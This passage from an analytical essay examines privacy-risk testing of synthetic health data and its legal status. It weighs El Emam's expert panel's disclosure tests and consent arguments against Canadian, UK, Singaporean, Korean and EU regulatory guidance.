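The panel's other recommended test is for attribute disclosure, which means inferring something sensitive about a person more accurately because their record was in the source data. The panel regards inferences from general patterns as knowledge, not a privacy violation. For example, if a synthetic table shows that smokers tend to have smaller babies, anyone can make a better guess about a smoker's baby, including one whose record was never in the source data. The panel leaves harm to people outside the dataset to a broader ethical review.

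To separate the two, an evaluator uses the synthetic data to predict a sensitive attribute for people in the source data and for people held back from it. The predictions will almost always be somewhat more accurate for people in the source data, because models generally do better on the records they learned from. The panel therefore considers the risk too high only if both the difference in accuracy and the accuracy for people in the source data exceed their thresholds.

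Pilgram and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of AUROC scores. In the first pair, the attacker scores 0.4 for people in the source data and 0.1 for people outside it, and in the second, 0.9 and 0.6. The difference is 0.3 both times, but 0.4 is worse than guessing, so only the second pair counts as disclosure. The first pair is a slightly odd example, because an attacker who reversed the predictions would score 0.6 for people in the source data and 0.9 for the others. The rule is still sensible, since a prediction that remains useless after a large improvement harms nobody.

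### What an average can hide

In *Synthetic Data: Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso argue that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymisation. They focus on the records that seem most exposed. The average risk can be low even when the risk to a particular patient is high, for example when the generator has memorised the record of someone with a rare combination of conditions.

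The panel objected to choosing vulnerable records in advance and wants risk calculated for every record first. A record may be called vulnerable because its disclosure would be especially harmful, as with an HIV diagnosis, or because it is rare, but neither guarantees that an attack on it will succeed. An evaluator who tests only such records may miss others that an attack could expose.

This is a good argument for testing everyone, but not for reporting only an average. An evaluator can satisfy both positions by testing every record and publishing the results for the worst ones. But $F_{\text{rel}}$ gives one score for the whole table. Trying every combination of quasi-identifiers finds the most effective attack on the table as a whole but doesn't identify the person most exposed.

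Suppose the source data holds 10,000 people from a population of 100,000. An attacker identifies 20 of them with certainty and makes no claims about anyone else. Precision is 1, but recall is only 0.002, so $F$ is 0.004 and $F_{\text{rel}}$ is −0.22. The attack scores worse than calling everyone a member, even though it has exposed 20 people. The panel allows evaluators to give precision more weight, but a common weighting ($\beta$ = 0.5) still gives −0.13. The negative scores for the cancer trials are therefore less reassuring than they look, and El Emam and his co-authors acknowledge in the 2022 paper that their results describe average performance, not the worst case.

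A better approach is to report how many members an attacker can find while making few false claims. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* does this for two generators and four diseases. When the attacker wrongly identified 5% of non-members as members, they found between 4.6% and 5.2% of actual members, about what guessing would achieve. This rules out a widespread leak, but 20 fully exposed people in a table of 10,000 would raise the expected figure only from 5% to 5.2%. Detecting them would require a much lower rate of false claims or a separate result for each record.

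### How often anyone runs these tests

El Emam noted in his slides and in the consensus study that many researchers never test privacy. *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data* likewise observes that synthetic data has been scrutinised less thoroughly than anonymised data. SYNTHIA discussed the review with three of the researchers behind it in May 2025. Raisaro was one of them, so the review is not entirely independent of the consensus study. The newer papers on leukaemia, small cohorts and rare diseases include privacy tests, but they use different attacks and scores, so it is hard to tell whether one table is safer than another.

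In a recent Canadian project, Reem Al-Saidi of the University of Windsor examined whether synthetic genomes reveal real people, testing them on the cohort of CanPath, Canada's largest population health study. The genomes came from a program called HAPNEST. Its developers' paper, *HAPNEST efficient large scale generation and evaluation of synthetic datasets*, presents public synthetic data as a welcome alternative to genetic records that are hard to share. CanPath's *How Do We Know Synthetic Data Is Protecting Privacy?* (2026) concludes that researchers must prove privacy, not assume it. Schaessens Coleman's *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private* (2026) also questions the common view that synthetic data is a safe way to share health information.

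*PRISM-G*, a method for scoring the privacy of synthetic genomes, measures signs of kinship and traits as well as closeness to real people, because a genome has vastly more positions than a patient table has columns and also carries information about relatives. On data from chromosome 1, loosening one generator's settings made its genomes less suspiciously close to real ones but strengthened the signs of kinship. The method has limited bearing on the tables El Emam studies, and the tests his panel recommends for tables do not check for relatives.

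## When synthetic data counts as personal information and who governs its use

Privacy law covers only personal information, so a synthetic table that passes the disclosure tests may fall outside the law. In slides for a 2025 talk in Seoul, El Emam listed this as a primary use of synthetic data, and wrote that organisations could then use and share the data with "reduced (minimal?) obligations". An organisation must first know whether it is allowed to train a generator on real records.

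### Consent to train a generator

El Emam has argued since 2020 that a hospital need not ask patients again before using information they gave for treatment to train a synthetic data generator. On the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's podcast, he reasoned that if a hospital must get consent to synthesize records, it might as well get consent to analyse the real ones. It would then have no reason to synthesize anything, and its patients would end up with less protection.

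This assumes that the hospital can get consent, and often it can't. In *Unlocking the Value of Data While Protecting Privacy*, Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim (2025), said that consent can be "entirely impracticable" when there are masses of people and no way to contact them. A hospital that can't ask a million former patients about synthesis can't ask them about their real records either. Under a consent rule, that hospital would probably leave the data unused rather than turn to identifiable data. Losing the use of the data is a real harm, but not the one El Emam describes.

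His argument works better for new patients, who can sign a consent form. Even for them, agreeing to a synthetic table is not equivalent to agreeing to share their own record, because some people would agree only to the synthetic table.

A better reason not to require consent is that doing so can bias the data. *An assessment of synthetic data generation, use and disclosure* (Pilgram, Fineberg and colleagues, 2025), a legal analysis that El Emam co-wrote, points out that people who consent to research tend to differ from those who don't, and are often healthier, better educated and wealthier. A generator trained only on their records would reproduce that bias, and synthesis could not recover the missing patients.

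Ontario's health privacy law lets hospitals and clinics de-identify health information without consent, and El Emam and his co-authors read this as covering synthesis. When Kosseim's office investigated medical clinics that had sold de-identified data to a company, it found that the law permitted de-identification without consent under certain conditions, but that anyone selling such data must say so clearly in a public notice. What counts as de-identified is less certain. A 2020 amendment allowed the government to set detailed requirements by regulation, but Kosseim said in May 2025 that it still had not done so.

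PIPEDA, the federal law that covers much of Canada's private sector, does not mention synthesis or any other way of making data less identifiable. As Pilgram and colleagues explain, it requires consent by default and allows an organisation to use information without consent "only if" a listed exception applies. No exception is specifically for creating non-identifiable data, so a strict reader would conclude that synthesis needs consent. Some lawyers reportedly argue instead that, given the law's purpose, it should not obstruct a step that protects privacy.

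The closest exception to the consent requirement is for statistical or scholarly research. It applies only if the research needs the information, consent is impracticable, and the organisation keeps the information confidential and tells the federal commissioner beforehand. Some synthesis projects could meet these conditions, but a company making a synthetic table to test its software probably could not. Hiring an outside firm to synthesise the data doesn't avoid the consent requirement, because the federal regulator treats the transfer as a use by the organisation that sends the records.

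El Emam says in his Seoul slides that organisations mostly don't seek consent. This may be legal, but Pilgram and colleagues found no court cases on synthetic data that would confirm it.

### Whether the output is personal information

El Emam has become more cautious about whether synthetic data counts as personal information. In his 2020 essay, he wrote that it "is not considered personal information" because its records have no one-to-one link to real people, with an exception for overfitting. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* (Pilgram, Ko and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, says that synthetic data falls outside privacy law "if, and only if" the remaining risks are very low, so its legal status depends on a test of those risks rather than on how the data was made.

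Whether synthetic data counts as personal information also depends on which risks the law covers. Canadian federal practice has mostly focused on identity disclosure. Quebec's regulation on anonymisation also covers the risk that someone could connect datasets about the same person, isolate a person within a dataset, or infer personal information. Under the narrower federal reading, almost any synthetic table would fall outside the law because its rows don't correspond to real people, even if an attacker could work out who was in the source data.

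In their analysis of federal law, Pilgram and colleagues call the narrow reading reasonable in practice for now, but recommend that future laws count inferences too. An organisation that relied on the narrow reading today would ignore membership and attribute disclosure, the two risks that El Emam's expert panel recommended testing for.

### The case against demanding zero risk

A regulator could avoid these difficulties by treating data as personal whenever any risk of re-identification remains. In his undated essay *Precaution, ethics and risk*, El Emam argues that nobody could meet this standard. Data with no such risk would be nearly useless, so nobody would make it. New public datasets could also help future attackers in ways nobody can predict. He compares this to encryption. A quantum computer may one day break the encryption that protects today's files, but no one would argue that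 we should therefore leave them unencrypted.

The comparison with encryption is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but a weaker defence of publishing data. Encrypting a file reduces risk compared with leaving it unprotected, even if someone breaks the encryption in twenty years. Publishing a synthetic table reduces risk only if the hospital would otherwise have shared something more revealing, and it adds risk if the hospital would have shared nothing.

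The hospital can also re-encrypt its own files when a method becomes weak, but it can't recall a synthetic table that other people have downloaded. Encryption has some of the same problem, since a thief who has copied a file can wait for a way to break it. The comparison favours El Emam in one respect, because broken encryption exposes every record in full, while a better attack on a synthetic table can extract only the information that the generator kept from the original records.

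So the analogy fits better for a table that stays in a controlled setting than for one posted online. El Emam does mention adding security and contractual controls, but for datasets that are not public.

El Emam accepts that whoever holds the data should have to show that the remaining risk is small. The federal regulator took the same position in March. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the personal information retention practices of Loblaw* (2026) examined a supermarket company that kept the purchase histories of people who had closed their loyalty accounts. Loblaw had removed names, phone numbers and email addresses and considered the rest anonymous, but the commissioner found that it had not shown this. For example, someone in a small community who bought supplies for a local event might be recognisable from that one purchase, which would reveal the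 rest of their shopping.

The commissioner's standard is "no serious possibility" of re-identification, which supports El Emam because it does not require zero risk. But under the finding, organisations must also keep reassessing the risk as attacks improve and more outside data becomes available. A hospital can reassess a synthetic table it has already published, but can do little if the table no longer meets the standard.

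### Who decides how low is low enough

El Emam writes in his essay that strong precedents exist for acceptable risk. Health Canada's threshold is 0.09, and Ontario's guidelines have given a range of 0.05 to 0.1, depending on how sensitive the data is. However, these figures are for identity disclosure, the risk that synthesis already reduces most. Pilgram and colleagues acknowledge in their federal analysis that no similar thresholds exist for inferences, and El Emam's expert panel could not agree on one for membership disclosure.

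El Emam's team interviewed 13 of Canada's 14 federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators to learn their views. The federal commissioner's office funded the project, according to El Emam's summary of *A Pan-Canadian Descriptive Study of Privacy Risks from Synthetic Data-Generation Practices* (2022). El Emam and Mosquera presented the results in March 2022 in *Managing & Regulating Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data*, slides copyrighted by Replica Analytics, the synthetic data company El Emam then ran.

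The regulators disagreed about whether organisations need consent to create non-identifiable data. Some said their law clearly permitted it, and others said they would accept it without consent because it protects people. Others said consent is unnecessary if the new use is consistent with the original one, while a fourth group said organisations must always ask. Pilgram reports in *How Canadian Regulators Approach De-Identification* that the majority would not require specific consent if the organisation did the work properly.

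They also disagreed about the finished data. A few positions came up:

- it falls outside privacy law, so no further duties apply;
- it should carry fewer duties than personal information;
- it needs no extra consent if the purpose is socially beneficial or a legitimate commercial one;
- it still needs regulation because the risk is not exactly zero.

Most wanted some regulation in proportion to the risk, mainly for ethical reasons. That would be stricter than the "minimal?" obligations on El Emam's slide.

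The interviews are better evidence about anonymisation in general than about synthetic data, which many of the regulators had never dealt with. The cases that had come up were a project in Alberta and a complaint about Facebook's use of synthetic data in software testing. The questions also assumed that the organisation had done the job properly, and one regulator remarked, "that often is the key question here".

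El Emam proposes a code of practice that a public body would approve and auditors would enforce. In his essay he reports strong agreement among the regulators that such codes are important. He adds that the burden of proof favours large organisations that can afford the expertise, and that a code would help smaller ones. A code would presumably also help his current company, which sells software for this kind of assessment.

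Outside Canada, Pilgram, Ko and colleagues found only three privacy regulators that had published specific guidance on synthetic data. Adeline Tung, one of the paper's four authors, works for Singapore's regulator, so the paper is not an independent assessment of that country's guide.

| | UK (2023) | Singapore (2024) | South Korea (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without new consent | Allowed on another lawful basis, such as legitimate interests | Allowed under exceptions, such as research | Allowed, though health research may need ethics review |
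| Privacy assessment of the output | Required | Good practice | Recommended, with a suggested panel of three or more experts |
| Risk thresholds | None | Borrowed from anonymisation standards, for identity disclosure only | A preferred value for one example measure, and a way to calculate others |
| Other checks | Quality and bias | Quality, and sensitive or misleading findings | Quality, bias and falsified data |

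All three accept that synthetic data can stop being personal information, but none sets a general threshold for when it does. An organisation that follows the guidance would still have to choose its own cutoff for most of the tests.

Regulators have since issued more guidance, but it has not closed this gap. In October 2025, Ontario's regulator replaced its 2016 de-identification guidelines, which El Emam had helped to update, with a 96-page document. The law firm BLG's summary, *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025), describes the document as guidance on turning personal information into data that does not identify individuals. The document is not the regulation that Ontario's health law allows for.

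The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July. The draft says that whether data is anonymous may vary from one organisation to another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that this depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. A synthetic table might then be anonymous for a university that receives it but not for the hospital that also holds the source data. This would help hospitals that share data with a single known partner more than hospitals that publish it online, where anyone might obtain it. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

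### Is synthetic data a legal loophole?

In The Lancet in 2022, Arora and Arora called synthetic patient data "a widening legal loophole". They feared that insurance and technology companies could share it without constraint, and might even use it to get around privacy law.

Pilgram and colleagues wrote their comparison of the three countries partly in reply to claims that there is no oversight, which they say misdescribe current practice. They argue that privacy law applies whenever a generator is trained on personal information, and that the output falls outside the law only if someone has shown the risk to be very low.

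This is a fair reply to the strongest version of the charge, but all three sets of guidance appeared after the Lancet article. They don't show that Arora and Arora were wrong to see a loophole, only that regulators have since begun to close it. Guidance also isn't binding as a statute is. The UK regulator can refer to its guidance when it decides whether an organisation broke the law, but Singapore's guide is only a set of good practices. Most countries have no specific guidance.

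Pilgram and colleagues give the example of an organisation that makes a synthetic table from public health research data, then uses it to profile customers for marketing. They say that UK law might allow this on the basis of legitimate interests, and that using synthetic data would help the organisation's case. The main obstacle is the regulator's recommendation to use anonymous information only in ways people would reasonably expect, which the profiling might go against. Arora and Arora were worried about a similar use.

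Enforcement is another weakness. The federal analysis notes that Canadian organisations mostly learn whether their methods were good enough after a complaint. A leak from a table won't prompt a complaint if nobody outside the organisation can detect it.

Mitchell and Redrup Hill (2023) think regulators may already be too cautious. In *Are synthetic health data 'personal data'?*, a report from the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, they examined UK and EU law and found an "orthodox" approach that presumes synthetic data is personal if the source data was, until someone demonstrates effective anonymisation. El Emam's 2020 essay in effect presumed the opposite, but his recent papers are much closer to the orthodox view.

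Mitchell and Redrup Hill warn that this approach is expensive for developers and may lead them to restrict data or make it less useful. It also makes people's right to correct inaccurate personal data difficult to apply, because it is hard to say what an accurate synthetic record would be, or whose it is. Mitchell and Redrup Hill suggest that regulators consider presuming some forms of synthetic data to be non-personal. The UK medicines regulator, which makes synthetic patient datasets itself, commissioned the report and worked closely with the foundation during the research.

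### When users can query the generator

Most of this discussion assumes that an organisation makes one table, checks it and hands it over. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, say that this describes products from roughly 2018 to 2022. Many current products let customers query the generator directly, produce as many tables as they like and request records for particular kinds of people. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that any claim of anonymity must therefore account for the generator and the best known attacks on it.

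El Emam's federal analysis instead recommends that evaluators judge the particular dataset an organisation discloses, because the same kind of generator can do well on one source and badly on another. This seems right for a single release, since an attacker has only that table, but it is inadequate if customers can keep requesting new data. Someone could request thousands of synthetic patients with a rare disease and a certain age and postcode, and learn far more about what the generator memorised than any one table would show.

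The two sides differ less about releasing the generator itself. The comparison of national guidance advises against disclosing it unless this is critical and a thorough risk assessment has been done. The Canadian regulators told El Emam's team that if someone can recover personal information from a model, the law should treat the model as personal information. But customers can still query a generator whose code and settings are kept secret. Ganev and De Cristofaro favour differential privacy because its limit covers everything the generator produces, however many tables customers request. El Emam's panel pointed out, though, that the limit gives little protection if epsilon is large.

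### The duties that remain

El Emam accepts that organisations still have some obligations when they use non-personal data. In his 2020 essay, he warns that people can use synthetic data to build models that discriminate. On the podcast he also worried about models that make "creepy" or surprising decisions, and called for an "ethics overlay" on how organisations use the data. Privacy tests can't detect these harms. For example, an insurer could learn from a perfectly anonymous table that people in one neighbourhood have more heart disease, and raise premiums for everyone who lives there.

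*Precaution, ethics and risk* considers two remedies. One is an ethics review whenever organisations use data, or models built from it, to make decisions. The other is to limit non-identifiable data to approved purposes and organisations. El Emam thinks these limits would soon be out of date unless the law defined them broadly. The UK regulator's guidance already requires organisations to detect and correct bias if they use synthetic data for decisions with legal or health consequences.

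He and his co-authors also want organisations to tell people that they use personal information to generate synthetic data, roughly how this works, what they do with the result and which rights no longer apply to it. This would at least let patients object to a use they dislike, although it is unclear whether they could stop it under PIPEDA.

Ethics review is harder to reconcile with the original case for synthetic data, which was partly about speed. Pilgram and colleagues cite health studies that did not need ethics approval because their synthetic data contained no actual patient information. Kosseim said it can be hard to coordinate ethics boards in several jurisdictions, and that many boards lack the capacity to answer promptly. Reviewing only the uses that lead to decisions would exempt teaching and software testing. It would still cover much of medical AI, since predictions about which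 patients will die are of little use unless someone acts on them.
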